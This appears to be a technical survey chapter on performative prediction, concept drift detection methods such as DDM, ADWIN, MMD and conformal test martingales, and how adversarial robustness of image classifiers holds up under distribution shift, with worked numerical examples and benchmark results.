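The cutoff of 55 is stable, yet it wrongly admits true scores from 45 to 49. The optimal cutoff of 60 makes no errors, but a school that starts at 50 and only retrains never reaches it. Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable and optimal models lie close together if the loss is strongly convex and the data respond weakly. This result does not apply to the example because a count of errors is not strongly convex.

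### When repeated retraining converges

Their main theorem concerns a defender who repeatedly fits the best model to the latest data:

θ(t+1) = the θ that minimizes the average of L(θ, x, y) over D(θ(t))

Three numbers decide whether this must converge. (Two of the symbols had other meanings earlier.)

- The sensitivity ε limits how strongly the data respond. If two models differ by a distance d, the distributions they provoke differ by at most εd in Wasserstein distance.
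- The smoothness β limits how fast the slope of the loss, taken with respect to θ, can change as the data or the parameters change.
- The strong convexity γ is the least curvature of the loss in θ. High curvature gives the loss a sharp minimum that is hard to move.

Retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

If two models are a distance d apart, their data differ by at most εd, so the slopes of the two average losses differ by at most βεd. Since the losses have curvature of at least γ, their minima are at most βεd/γ apart. Retraining moves each model to its minimum, so if βε/γ is below 1, each round brings the models closer together, and repeated retraining converges to the same point from any starting model.

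Estimating a mean is the simplest case. Suppose the average of the data is 10 + s·θ when the published estimate is θ, and each new estimate is the average just observed:

θ(t+1) = 10 + s·θ(t)

The sensitivity is the size of s. For squared error, β and γ are both 2, so the estimates must converge if s lies between −1 and 1. Starting from 0:

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
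| s = −0.5 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 7.5 | 6.25 | 6.88 |
| s = −1.2 | 0 | 10 | −2 | 12.4 | −4.88 | 15.86 |

The stable estimate is 10/(1 − s), and each round multiplies the distance from it by s. With s = −0.5, the estimates converge to 6.67. With s = −1.2, a stable estimate exists at about 4.55, but each correction overshoots it by more than the last.

No general guarantee of convergence can hold above this sensitivity limit, although particular problems may still converge. Perdomo and colleagues simulated loan applicants who adjusted three of ten financial features in response to a credit model. Retraining converged within a few rounds when the response was weak and diverged when it was strong. A variant that changed the model slightly after each deployment also converged under weak responses, even though every sensitivity they tried exceeded the variant's theoretical limit.

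### Retraining on older data

Retraining on old data as well as new can stop the swings. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that this method converges for a wider class of problems than retraining on new data alone. In the example with s = −1.2, averaging all the data so far gives estimates of 10, 4, 4.4 and 4.48, which approach 4.55.

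But old data slow the response to ordinary drift. If the constant 10 in the example jumps to 20 after 100 rounds, the estimate based on all past data needs about 37 more rounds to get halfway to its new stable value. A defender facing both drift and reacting opponents therefore has reasons both to keep old data and to discard them.

Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, analysed this mixture of causes. In their model a share α of the data comes from an outside distribution P(t), which changes over time but ignores the model:

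D(t, θ) = (1 − α)·D(θ) + α·P(t)

Retraining on the latest data now contracts towards the current stable model if ε < γ/((1 − α)β). This condition is easier to meet because the outside data dilute the reaction. With s = −1.2 and α = 0.5, the effective response is −0.6, so the estimates no longer diverge. However, the stable model moves whenever P(t) does. Lee and Zrnic proved that the total excess loss over deploying the current stable model in every round is at most proportional to the starting error plus the path length of the stable models.

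They illustrated this with simulated reactions to a credit-scoring model. When the outside distribution stayed fixed, a larger outside share reduced the excess loss. When they drew a new outside distribution at random each round, a larger share increased the loss because each round's data were a poor guide to the next. Slow outside drift can thus make a reactive system easier to manage, while erratic drift makes retraining ineffective even if nobody reacts to the model.

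### Abrupt reactions

The sensitivity condition requires that a small change in the model have only a small effect on the data. Decisions based on a cutoff often violate it. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) cite schools in Wisconsin that help pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff, which causes a jump in actual graduation rates at that point. Fraud data could change as abruptly if fraudsters abandoned a method once it stopped making money.

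In an extreme case from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 1 if the model predicts at most ½ and 0 if it predicts more. No single prediction is stable, and retraining on the latest outcome makes the prediction alternate between 0 and 1 and miss every time. Even when the data respond smoothly, a stable model can be hard to find. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proved that the search is PPAD-hard once the sensitivity exceeds the limit, so nobody knows an efficient general method for it.

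Farina and Perdomo avoid both obstacles by randomizing. They start from a no-regret algorithm, whose average regret (the gap between its average loss and that of the best single model chosen in hindsight) shrinks towards zero over time. Retraining on all past data is one such algorithm if the loss is strongly convex. The defender keeps the models from every round and deploys one of them at random. On the data that this mixture provokes, no single model can beat it by more than the algorithm's average regret. The result holds however abruptly the data respond.

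In the alternating example, retraining on all past outcomes gives predictions of 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6 and so on, approaching 0.5. The squared error falls from 1 to about 0.25, the lowest possible here, but every prediction is still off by about 0.5. A mixture of spam filters could meet the same guarantee and still miss most spam, as long as no fixed filter would catch more of the spam sent in response to the mixture.

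### Delay, partial knowledge and new methods

D(θ) describes the data after everyone has finished reacting. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that this may take hours for drivers who follow a navigation system but years for loan applicants. If the defender can learn about the reaction only from real deployments, finding a good model may take impractically long, and Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no solution.

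A delay does not always prevent convergence. If the mean in the example responds to the previous estimate instead of the current one, the estimates with s = −0.5 still settle but take twice as many rounds. A gradual reaction can help. Suppose s = −1.2, but the data move only halfway towards their final average before each retraining. The estimates then run 10, 4, 4.6 and 4.54 and no longer swing as they would if the defender waited for the full reaction each time.

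Opponents may also know little about the model at first, although Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning* gives efficient algorithms for reverse-engineering a linear classifier. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) studies applicants who must estimate the classifier from examples. Their mistakes can hurt a designer who expected them to respond to the actual classifier. If the school secretly raises its cutoff to 60, a qualified applicant who has a true score of 55 and still believes the cutoff is 50 won't inflate their score, and the school will reject them.

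New methods of attack cause a deeper problem because they violate Perdomo and colleagues' assumption that deploying the same model twice produces the same distribution both times. Dalvi and colleagues observed that spammers turned to other tricks once filters could recognize inserted words and broken-up spellings. The outside distribution in Lee and Zrnic's model can change over time, but by definition it does not depend on the deployed model, so it cannot represent a trick invented to defeat that model.

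A defender also cannot look up the sensitivity of real opponents. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no study that has recorded D(θ) by deploying a series of models and measuring the response to each. Such a study would be expensive and possibly unethical, and its results would apply only to the models tested. The credit experiments use real financial records, but the researchers specified the borrowers' reactions themselves.

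## How drift is detected and which drifts a detector must miss

Defenders can try to detect drift even when they cannot predict it. Drift detectors differ mainly in which data they use. Some track the model's errors and need labels, while others need only the inputs. Neither kind can detect every drift, however much data it receives.

### Tracking the error rate

While the data distribution stays the same, a model that keeps learning should make fewer errors as examples accumulate. Gama, Medas and colleagues (2004), in *Learning with Drift Detection*, therefore took a significant rise in the error rate as a sign of drift. If p is the error rate over the i labelled cases since the last change, its standard deviation is

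s = √( p(1 − p) / i )

Their Drift Detection Method stores the values p_min and s_min from the moment when p + s was lowest, and applies two limits:

- warning if p + s ≥ p_min + 2·s_min
- alarm if p + s ≥ p_min + 3·s_min

If the lowest point comes after 1,000 labelled cases with a 5% error rate, s_min is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000), or 0.0069, so the warning level is 6.4% and the alarm level is 7.1%. After an alarm, the method trains a new model using only the examples since the warning. If the error rate falls back after a warning, the method treats the warning as false and keeps the old model.

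Because p covers every case since the last change, new errors raise it more slowly after a long quiet period. If the true error rate in the example jumps to 20%, p + s reaches the alarm level after about 100 more cases. If the jump comes after 10,000 quiet cases instead of 1,000, reaching the alarm level takes about 300 more cases, even though that level is then lower, at 5.7%.

Gama and colleagues tested the detector on an artificial stream in which each input was a point in a square and the labels on the two sides of a curve swapped. The detector reduced a neural network's final error rate from 48.9% to 1.9%. For gradual drift between four circles, it reduced the network's error rate only from 23.3% to 22.5%. They also predicted whether Australian electricity prices would rise or fall. On the last day of the data, a decision tree trained on all earlier records had an error rate of 18.7%.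 Using the detector to choose the training period lowered this to 10.4%, equal to the best result of a search over more than a hundred training periods that used the test answers.

Many later detectors use the same idea with a different statistic. The Early Drift Detection Method, for example, measures how many cases separate one error from the next, which reveals gradual drift sooner but is more sensitive to noise. Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, compared fifteen methods that rely on a model's performance. One based on Fisher's exact test, a test for small counts, did best in its group on artificial streams with abrupt drift and worst on recorded electricity prices and network traffic. Results on artificial drift therefore don't reliably predict which detector will work best in use.

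Prior shift alone can also set off the alarm. If spam in the earlier example rose from 10% to 40% of mail, the unchanged filter's error rate would rise from 2.8% to 5.2%.

### ADWIN's adaptive window

An engineer could instead calculate the error rate over a fixed number of recent cases, but would then have to choose that number. A short window reacts quickly but gives noisy estimates, and a long one is steadier but slower. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, let the data determine the length. Their method, ADWIN, repeats three steps:

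1. Add the newest outcome to the window, as 1 for an error and 0 for a correct prediction.
2. Cut the window into an older and a newer part at every possible point, and compare the error rates of the two parts.
3. If any difference exceeds a threshold, report drift and drop the oldest outcomes until no cut exceeds it.

The window thus grows while the data are stable and shrinks after a change. For a window of n outcomes, with n₀ in the older part and n₁ in the newer, the basic threshold is

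√( ln(4n/δ) / 2m ), where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

The parameter δ sets the tolerance for false alarms. With 1,000 outcomes and δ = 0.05, the method raises an alarm only if the error rates of two equal halves differ by at least 15 percentage points, or if the last 100 outcomes differ from the other 900 by at least 25. If the error rate jumped from 5% to 20% after 1,000 stable cases, the method would need about 350 more cases to detect the change, compared with about 100 for the Drift Detection Method. It is slower, but Bifet and Gavaldà proved limits on its rates of false alarms and missed changes. Practical versions lower the threshold when the outcomes vary little, so they react faster when errors are rare.

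### Comparing two windows of inputs

When labels are late or missing, most detectors compare two windows of inputs. *One or two things we know about concept drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) describes this in four stages. The detector selects a reference window and a recent window, summarizes the data in each, measures the distance between the summaries, and converts that distance to a common scale, often a p-value, which is the chance of a distance at least this large if nothing had changed. The reference window may stay fixed, grow with the stream, or slide just behind the recent window.

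For a single numerical feature, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the share of each window at or below x, for every value x. Its statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. Suppose 40% of last month's messages have at most 50 words and 62% of this month's do, so the statistic is at least 0.22. With 100 messages in each window, a statistic above about 0.19 is significant at the 5% level, so the test reports drift.

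Inputs usually have many features, and a common approach is to test each one separately and report drift if any test detects it. With 50 independent features tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 92%. Testing each feature at the 0.1% level lowers this to about 5%, but raises the gap needed to detect drift from 0.19 to about 0.28.

Testing features separately also misses any change in how they occur together. In this invented example, the way messages combine links and attachments reverses completely:

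| | Both | Link only | Attachment only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| After | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% |

In both periods, half of all messages contain a link and half contain an attachment, so a feature-by-feature test cannot detect this drift, however much data it has.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole inputs instead. It uses a kernel, a function that scores how similar two inputs are, and its square is

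MMD² = average similarity within the old data + average similarity within the new data − 2 × average similarity between old and new

Let two messages have similarity 1 if they agree on both features, 0.5 if they differ in one and 0.25 if they differ in both. Within either period, half of all pairs agree on both features and half differ in both, so the average similarity is 0.625. An old and a new message always differ in exactly one feature, so their similarity is always 0.5. MMD² is 0.625 + 0.625 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.25, compared with zero if there were no drift.

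The MMD between two windows of real data is slightly above zero even without drift. To test whether a value is significant, the detector pools the windows, shuffles the inputs between them a few thousand times and recalculates MMD each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a value at least as large as the original. For many standard kernels, the true MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so with enough data the test can detect any difference between them.

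When Hinder and colleagues reversed the sign of the correlation between two features in the survey's experiments, the feature-by-feature test performed little better than chance. The kernel methods did not have this problem, but their advantage depends on finding the relevant features. All the detectors became much worse when the researchers added features that did not drift, because a change in a few features then had less effect on the similarity of whole inputs.

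Other detectors train a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones and report drift if the classifier does better than guessing. A linear classifier can miss drift that a more flexible one would find. Among more specialized designs, CADE and Transcendent flag individual inputs that fit the training data poorly, while margin-density detection counts inputs near the decision boundary. Another specialized detector is built on a Boltzmann machine, a type of neural network.

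### Concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged

No detector that uses only inputs can reveal a pure concept shift. Such a shift leaves p(x) unchanged, so anything calculated from the inputs has the same distribution before and after it. The chance of an alarm after the shift therefore equals the detector's false alarm rate. In the artificial stream with swapped labels, the points in the square had the same distribution throughout, so even a perfect test for changes in the inputs would have found nothing, even though the old rule became wrong for every point.

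Monitoring a fixed model's confidence does not detect a pure concept shift, because confidence also depends only on the input. The same limit applies to methods that estimate errors without labels to separate harmful shifts from harmless ones. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) uses a second model to predict which inputs will have large errors. It raises an alarm when a lower bound on the share of such inputs in deployment exceeds an upper bound on their share in the original data, plus a tolerance. This should reduce alarms about harmless shifts. But the second model learned which inputs are difficult from the old relation between inputs and labels, so its predictions are also out of date after a pure concept shift.

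Detecting such a shift requires labels. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025), for example, adapts an input-based detector to concept shift by calculating its scores separately for each label. Error-rate detectors, in contrast, miss changes in the inputs that do not yet affect accuracy. Hinder and colleagues therefore advise against using them to monitor equipment, where a change may indicate a fault even if it does not affect a model's predictions.

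### Limiting false alarms over an unlimited period

Repeating a test also makes a false alarm more likely. If nothing changes, a test at the 5% level on 60 independent windows has a 95% chance of raising at least one. A stricter level only delays the first false alarm. Sequential methods instead limit the chance of ever raising one, and much recent work does this by treating detection as a betting game.

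Each new input receives a score, such as the classifier's uncertainty about it. Its rank r is the share of reference scores that are no higher. Without drift, and with a large reference sample, r is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. An imaginary bettor starts with one unit of money and chooses a stake η between −2 and 2 before each input arrives. The input then multiplies the bettor's wealth by

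1 + η(r − ½)

Without drift this factor averages 1, so no strategy makes a profit on average. Ville's inequality then guarantees that the chance of wealth ever reaching 1/α is at most α. An alarm set at 20 units therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever going off falsely, and one set at 100 units, the example in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026), has at most a 1% chance. If drift raises every rank to 0.8 and the bettor stakes η = 1, wealth grows by 30% with each input and passes 20 units on the twelfth. Statisticians call this record of wealth a conformal test martingale.

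The original version adds each new score to the reference sample. After a shift, the shifted scores accumulate there, so later ones look normal again. A fixed reference sample avoids this, but its sampling error can make ordinary data look slightly unusual forever. Shaer and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty from the return on each bet, in proportion to the uncertainty about the reference distribution. With 1,000 reference scores and 95% confidence, the average rank must differ from ½ by more than about 0.043 for the bettor to gain on average. With 100 scores, the threshold rises to about 0.136, so smaller shifts may never raise an alarm.

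A long period without drift also delays detection once drift begins. A bettor who always stakes η = 1 typically loses about 4.4% of their wealth per input while nothing changes, because a loss of a given percentage outweighs an equal percentage gain. After 4,000 such inputs, the bettor would need about 690 inputs at 30% growth to get back to the initial one unit. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026) solve this in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* by dividing the initial unit among many bettors, one for each possible starting time, who hold their shares until they start betting. The bettor who starts at input 4,001 receives only about 2.5 millionths of a unit, but at 30% growth reaches one unit in about 50 inputs.

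The delay still grows with the length of the quiet period, but only logarithmically, and Liu and colleagues proved that no method with this kind of false-alarm limit can avoid such growth. They tested their detector on photographs, using a classifier's uncertainty as the score and 1,000 reference images. When corrupted images followed 8,000 clean ones, it needed a median of 51 corrupted images to raise an alarm, compared with 245 for Shaer and colleagues' method. Liu and colleagues' theory of detection delays covers only a single change to a new, fixed distribution, not recurring drift.

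A detector that bets on whether ranks are high or low also misses a change that makes both extremes more common. In *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, Kuang and Xia (2026) increased the standard deviation of simulated scores from 1 to 1.5 without moving their centre. The detectors that bet on high or low ranks almost never raised an alarm within 1,000 inputs, while one that bet on how far ranks were from the middle almost always did.

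Kuang and Xia also found a way to reuse a fixed reference sample without charging for each stake. The n reference scores divide the number line into n + 1 intervals, and without drift the first new score is equally likely to fall in any of them. Each score that lands in an interval is evidence that more of the distribution lies there. If N earlier scores have landed in an interval, the chance that score number t does so is

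(1 + N) / (n + t)

With nine reference scores, for example, the first new score has a 1 in 10 chance of landing in any given interval, and the second has a 2 in 11 chance of landing in the same interval as the first. Bets at these exact odds are fair. On corrupted images with only 50 reference scores, this method reached an 80% detection rate after 20 images, while the method of Shaer and colleagues needed 94 images to reach the same rate.

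A small reference sample limits every detection method, because watching the stream for longer reveals nothing more about the old distribution. Suppose the old scores are Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and the new ones are 0.5 higher. By Kuang and Xia's bound, no method that keeps false alarms below 5% for every possible distribution can detect this shift more than 72% of the time from 20 reference scores, even if it runs forever.

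Implementation choices can also remove the mathematical guarantee. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) applies a conformal martingale with a frozen reference sample but does not prove that its bets remain fair when the sample is reused, so it reports its false-alarm rates as measurements on test streams rather than as a limit that holds for any period.

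### Streams that drift without detection

A detector can use a perfect distance measure and unlimited data and still miss drift because of the windows it compares. In *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, Hinder and colleagues proved exactly when this happens. Let D_t(S) be the chance that an input arriving at time t belongs to a set S. If inputs arrive at a steady rate, a two-window detector misses the drift entirely if and only if

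average of D_t(S) over W₁ = average of D_t(S) over W₂

for every set S and every pair of windows W₁ and W₂ that it compares. The reason is that the detector receives only the mixture of inputs in each window, without their order. A true distance between distributions is zero if and only if the distributions are equal, so identical mixtures give no alarm and different ones do. The blind spot therefore depends on the windows and not on the choice of distance.

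A test that compares two adjacent sliding windows of 100 samples misses the drift in a stream that alternates between distributions P and Q every 50 samples. Each window always contains 50 samples from each distribution, so the test finds no difference between the two windows. For example, a window covering samples 31 to 130 contains 20 samples from P, then 50 from Q, then 30 from P.

The same holds for any pattern that repeats every 100 samples. If the reference window is fixed, the pattern must also have the same average as the reference to go undetected. A growing reference window misses fewer drifts, because the distribution can vary freely only before the first comparison and must then stay constant at its earlier average. Detectors that move forward in whole chunks miss more drifts, because a drift within a chunk can go undetected.

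Hinder and colleagues tested these predictions on artificial streams of 1,000 samples, with recent windows of 100 samples and an MMD test that used 2,500 shuffles. For each stream they recorded the smallest p-value that occurred anywhere in it, so a value near zero means that the detector found the drift. The table gives the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile over 500 runs, for detectors whose reference window is sliding or starts with 100 samples:

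| Stream | Fixed reference | Growing reference | Sliding reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic | 0.28–0.63 | 0.00 | 0.27–0.39 |
| Random for 100 samples, then constant | 0.31–0.59 | 0.27–0.39 | 0.00 |
| Random for 100 samples, then periodic | 0.26–0.49 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Each windowing scheme missed drift in some streams where another scheme detected it clearly, so the missed drifts were large enough to detect. Extending the fixed reference window to 150 samples made the drift in the periodic stream detectable, because the window no longer contained a whole number of cycles. With one exception, the results matched the theory across all the combinations tested, including those with longer reference windows.

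These streams were designed to hide drift, and Hinder and colleagues warn that such constructions may be numerically unstable. But an exact match is not always necessary. If the alternating stream switched every 55 samples instead of every 50, the share of P in two adjacent windows would differ by at most 10 percentage points, which a test on 100 samples can easily miss.

The blind spot can also be useful. Engineers look for leaks in water networks by monitoring changes in pressure, but pressure also changes with demand, which varies between day and night and between weekdays and weekends. Hinder and colleagues used an MMD-based detector to compare adjacent windows of pressure readings. One-day windows contained a full daily cycle but still led to alarms at weekends. One-week windows all contained the same mixture of weekdays and weekends, so the detector responded mainly to the leak. But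 a fault that recurred every week would stand out only when it began, because from then on both windows would contain it.

### Combining detectors and testing within one window

A combination of detectors misses a drift only if every detector in it does, so it helps to combine detectors that miss different drifts. Adding a pair of 150-sample windows to the 100-sample pair makes it possible to detect the stream that alternates every 50 samples, because P then makes up two thirds of one window and one third of the next. But both pairs miss a stream that alternates every 25 samples. In theory, the only stream that pairs of 100-sample and 101-sample windows would both miss is one that never changes. In practice, for either of these alternating streams, the number of samples from P in adjacent 101-sample windows would differ by at most one, which is far too little to detect.

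*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) warns that a monitoring system with a single detection method will have unknown blind spots. A system with several methods can have them too if the methods share an assumption. For example, tests that examine one feature at a time miss changes that appear only in the relationships between features, even if the tests use windows of different lengths. Similarly, combining different input tests does not reveal pure concept shift.

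Using more detectors also raises the chance of a false alarm. If two detectors each have at most a 5% chance of ever raising one, the chance that at least one of them does can reach 10%. Betting methods can keep the limit at 5% by averaging the bettors' wealth. Kuang and Xia split the initial unit equally between a bettor on high or low ranks and a bettor on distance from the middle, and raised the alarm when their combined wealth reached the usual threshold. At worst, the successful bettor has to double its wealth once more, which takes about three extra inputs at 30% growth per input.

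The other remedy is to test whether inputs within a single window depend on their arrival time, instead of comparing two windows. One such test checks whether inputs that arrive close together are more similar than inputs that arrive far apart. A 100-sample window of the alternating stream contains runs of up to 50 samples from the same distribution, so the dependence is strong. Hinder and colleagues state that detectors of this kind are not vulnerable to the window-based constructions. Their survey also recommends single-window tests when several drifts may occur close together, although these tests need more data because they assume less about the form of the drift. Very fast alternation remains a practical problem because, if the stream switches after every sample or two, a limited sample looks much like a steady mixture of P and Q.

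Detecting pure concept shift still requires labels, but an error-rate detector can run on a random sample of inputs labeled by analysts. *TESSERACT* cites 80 labels a day for an average company. At that rate, the Drift Detection Method would detect the earlier example's jump from 5% to 20% errors after a little more than one day's labels, plus any delay in labeling.

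## Image experiments: how much adversarial robustness survives a shift

Drift detectors can show that inputs have changed, but not how well the model still resists attack. Researchers have measured this mainly on image classifiers, by attacking the same adversarially trained model on images like its training data and on shifted ones. Most of these experiments date from 2020 to 2024. In the largest, the share of images that models classified correctly under attack fell by an average of 18 to 27 percentage points when the images shifted. Much of the protection usually survives, but it disappears almost completely on some kinds of images.

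### RobustBench and OODRobustBench

The usual measure of robustness is robust accuracy, the share of images that a model classifies correctly under attack. Researchers estimate it by running strong attacks and counting the images the model still classifies correctly. This gives only an upper limit, because a better attack might fool the model more often. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, found that many published defences were less robust than reported. They set up a public leaderboard that tests every model with the same four attacks, three white-box and one black-box. On CIFAR-10, the attacker may usually change each colour value of each pixel by up to 8/255, or about 3% of its range. In late 2020, the top model on RobustBench had a robust accuracy of 65.9% against changes of this size, and an ordinarily trained model had 0%.

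The leaderboard accepts only models that always give the same answer for the same input, have usable gradients and do not run an optimization while classifying. Models that break these rules often defeat standard attacks without being any more robust. The rule against optimization also excludes some defences based on test-time adaptation, in which a model updates itself from the unlabelled inputs it classifies.

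The leaderboard for attacks uses test images from the same distribution as the training images. In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) extended the test to shifted images and unfamiliar attacks. They evaluated 706 models, 187 from published work and the rest their own. Nearly all were adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 or on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs with 1,000 classes.

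Their 23 dataset shifts include four natural ones for each collection, such as newly gathered photographs, artistic renderings and household objects seen from unusual angles. The other 15 are artificial corruptions such as noise, blur and fog, each at five levels of severity. The natural shifts and the corruptions each count for half of a model's score. On all of these images, the attacker uses the type and strength of attack that the model was trained against. In a separate test on unshifted images, the attacker uses six attacks that the model was not trained against. Two use a larger budget or a different norm, and the other four, which include recolouring and warping the image, are not limited by any such norm.

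These test sets have no time order. Each compares a fixed model's performance before and after a single shift, so the results cannot show how fast robustness decays or whether retraining restores it. The test sets also don't cover concept shift, since a drawing of a dog still counts as a dog. Most of the attacks are small changes to pixels, so the benchmark does not represent attackers who gain new capabilities, as malware authors do.

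### How much robustness the models lost

Li and colleagues found these average falls in robust accuracy, in percentage points:

| Training images and attack | Shifted images, familiar attack | Original images, unfamiliar attacks |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 18 | 18 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 20 | 42 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 27 | 22 |

Some individual shifts reduced robustness by more than the average across shifts. CIFAR-10 models trained against ℓ∞ attacks lost an average of 38 points on artistic renderings, 32 under changed contrast and 30 in fog. The artistic renderings include no airplanes or horses, so part of the 38-point loss may come from prior shift.

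The model with the highest robust accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 images provides a real example of the four measurements described earlier:

| | Without attack | With attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | 93.2% | 70.7% |
| Shifted images | 76.0% | 44.4% |

Among images that the model classified correctly before the attack, the attack succeeds on 24% without the shift and 42% with it. The shift alone lowers accuracy by 17 points, and the attack alone lowers it by about 23. If the two drops simply added together, accuracy on shifted images under attack would be 53.5%, nine points higher than the model achieved. The shift therefore made the images harder to classify and also weakened the model's protection against attack.

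Li and colleagues conclude that more robust models lose more robust accuracy when conditions change. Averaged over shifted images and unfamiliar attacks, this model lost about 31 points, while the weakest in their table of published CIFAR-10 models lost 18. But the two kept almost the same share of their original robust accuracy, 57% and 58%, and the stronger model remained well ahead, with 40% compared with 25%. Progress on the original benchmark therefore carried over to new conditions, but only in part.

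A few models did much worse under shift than their leaderboard rankings suggested. One, trained with a method called HAT, lost 46 points under Gaussian noise, compared with an average loss of 9. It ranked 22nd on the original images but 57th when shifts and unfamiliar attacks were included. Three other models trained with HAT had no such problem, so the method is probably not the cause. Models trained with AutoAugment or IDBH, two schemes that apply random transformations to training images, consistently had similarly large drops. Li and colleagues suspect a transformation that only these two schemes use, but they did not test this. Until the cause is known, the only way to tell whether a particular model has this weakness is to test it under noise.

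### The linear trend and its predicted ceiling

For most of the dataset shifts, a model's robust accuracy on shifted images follows a straight line:

robust accuracy after the shift ≈ a × robust accuracy before it + b

The line accounts for more than 90% of the variation between models under most shifts. Earlier research had found such lines for clean accuracy, but making a model more robust often lowers its accuracy, so it was not obvious that robustness would follow one too. On CIFAR-10, a model's clean accuracy before a shift did not predict its robust accuracy afterwards.

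Extending the line to 100% robustness before the shift gives a predicted upper limit for robustness after it. Li and colleagues put this limit at 66% for CIFAR-10 models trained against ℓ∞ attacks, 71% for those trained against ℓ2 attacks and 43% for ImageNet models. The slope for a single shift can be very low. For fog on ImageNet it is about 0.1, so ten more points of robustness on clear images correspond to about one more point in fog.

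Two ImageNet models from one research group show roughly how the 43% arises. A small network, ResNet-50, has a robust accuracy of 32.0% before the shift and 9.2% after it. The best model, Swin-L, has 59.8% before and 23.6% after. The line through these two points has a slope of 0.52, and extending it to 100% robust accuracy before the shift gives 44% after it.

The 43% estimate is a long extrapolation, since no ImageNet model in the study exceeded 60% before the shift. It also depends on which models the line is fitted to. Two ConvNeXt networks with the same training but different sizes score 52.7% and 57.8% before the shift, and 19.4% and 23.1% after it. A line through these points, extended to 100% before the shift, gives 54% after it. A two-point line is crude, but the full analysis has a related weakness. When Li and colleagues removed the weaker CIFAR-10 models, the fit became much worse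 for noise, fog, contrast and a few other shifts, so the models that depart from the line are mostly strong ones. The 43% is best read as a forecast for the training methods of 2023, which better methods could exceed.

How well robustness to a familiar attack predicts robustness to an unfamiliar one depends on how similar the two attacks are. Robustness under one norm or budget was a good predictor of robustness under another. But among CIFAR-10 models trained against ℓ∞ attacks, ℓ∞ robustness had almost no correlation with robustness to warped images, so a model can rank higher on the leaderboard without getting any better at resisting warping.

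Li and colleagues measured how often pairs of models gave the same answer on attacked images. For the two shifts they tested, agreement on the shifted images was also almost perfectly linearly related to agreement on the original images. Measuring agreement does not require correct labels, so when labels are late, an engineer could perhaps use it to estimate how much robustness remains after a shift, though not after a pure concept shift.

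### Methods that beat the trend

A training method improves robustness to the shift itself only if it places models above the line that predicts robust accuracy on shifted images from robust accuracy on original ones. Training on extra data mostly moves models along this line. In one comparison, extra synthetic images raised robust accuracy from 57.2% to 66.2% on original images and from 35.9% to 42.8% on shifted ones, but the models trained with and without them were both less than one point above the line.

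Three methods did much better against unfamiliar attacks. A model trained with one of them, hypersphere embedding, kept a robust accuracy of 46%, 16 points above the line, while a similar model without it kept 28%. The hypersphere embedding model rose from 70th place to third in the overall ranking. On shifted images, however, the three methods gave almost no extra protection. The hypersphere embedding model was slightly below the line, and the other two methods also stayed within about one point of it. A fourth method, variation regularization, gained about two points relative to the line on shifted images but lowered clean accuracy by nearly 14 points.

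Methods designed for natural shift do not protect against attack either. CARD-Deck, then first on RobustBench's leaderboard for corrupted images, classified 83.5% of shifted images correctly without an attack and 0.5% with one. Li and colleagues also tested a method that combines training against several attacks with a technique for natural shift. Its robust accuracy on shifted images was 26.2%, compared with 30.2% for ordinary adversarial training on the same type of network, though they still regard such combinations as promising.

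### Robustness on unseen domains

Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, reached the more hopeful conclusion that robustness generalizes to unseen domains, where a domain is a source or style of image. They adversarially trained networks on several domains at once and tested them on an unseen one. In the PACS collection, for example, a network might learn from photographs, paintings and cartoons and then classify sketches. The results below are averages over several training runs. The last column gives the clean accuracy of networks with ordinary training.

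| Collection | Robust accuracy, seen domains | Robust accuracy, unseen domain | Clean accuracy, unseen domain | Clean accuracy, unseen domain, ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS (four styles of image) | 76.0% | 56.7% | 75.3% | 80.2% |
| OfficeHome (everyday objects) | 52.3% | 34.0% | 52.2% | 58.9% |
| VLCS (four photo collections) | 58.8% | 47.1% | 69.2% | 74.6% |
| TerraIncognita (wildlife cameras) | 52.9% | 4.0% | 27.5% | 44.1% |
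| CAMELYON17 (tissue from hospitals) | 83.3% | 61.0% | 91.4% | 93.6% |

On the first four collections, robust accuracy fell by 12 to 49 points, and by 25 on average. The loss is about as large as in OODRobustBench, so the two studies differ mainly in what they compare it with. Li and colleagues compare a model's robustness after the shift with its robustness before. Alhamoud and colleagues also compare it with the robustness of an ordinarily trained network, which is close to zero in every domain, so 57% on an unseen style of image is a success by that standard.

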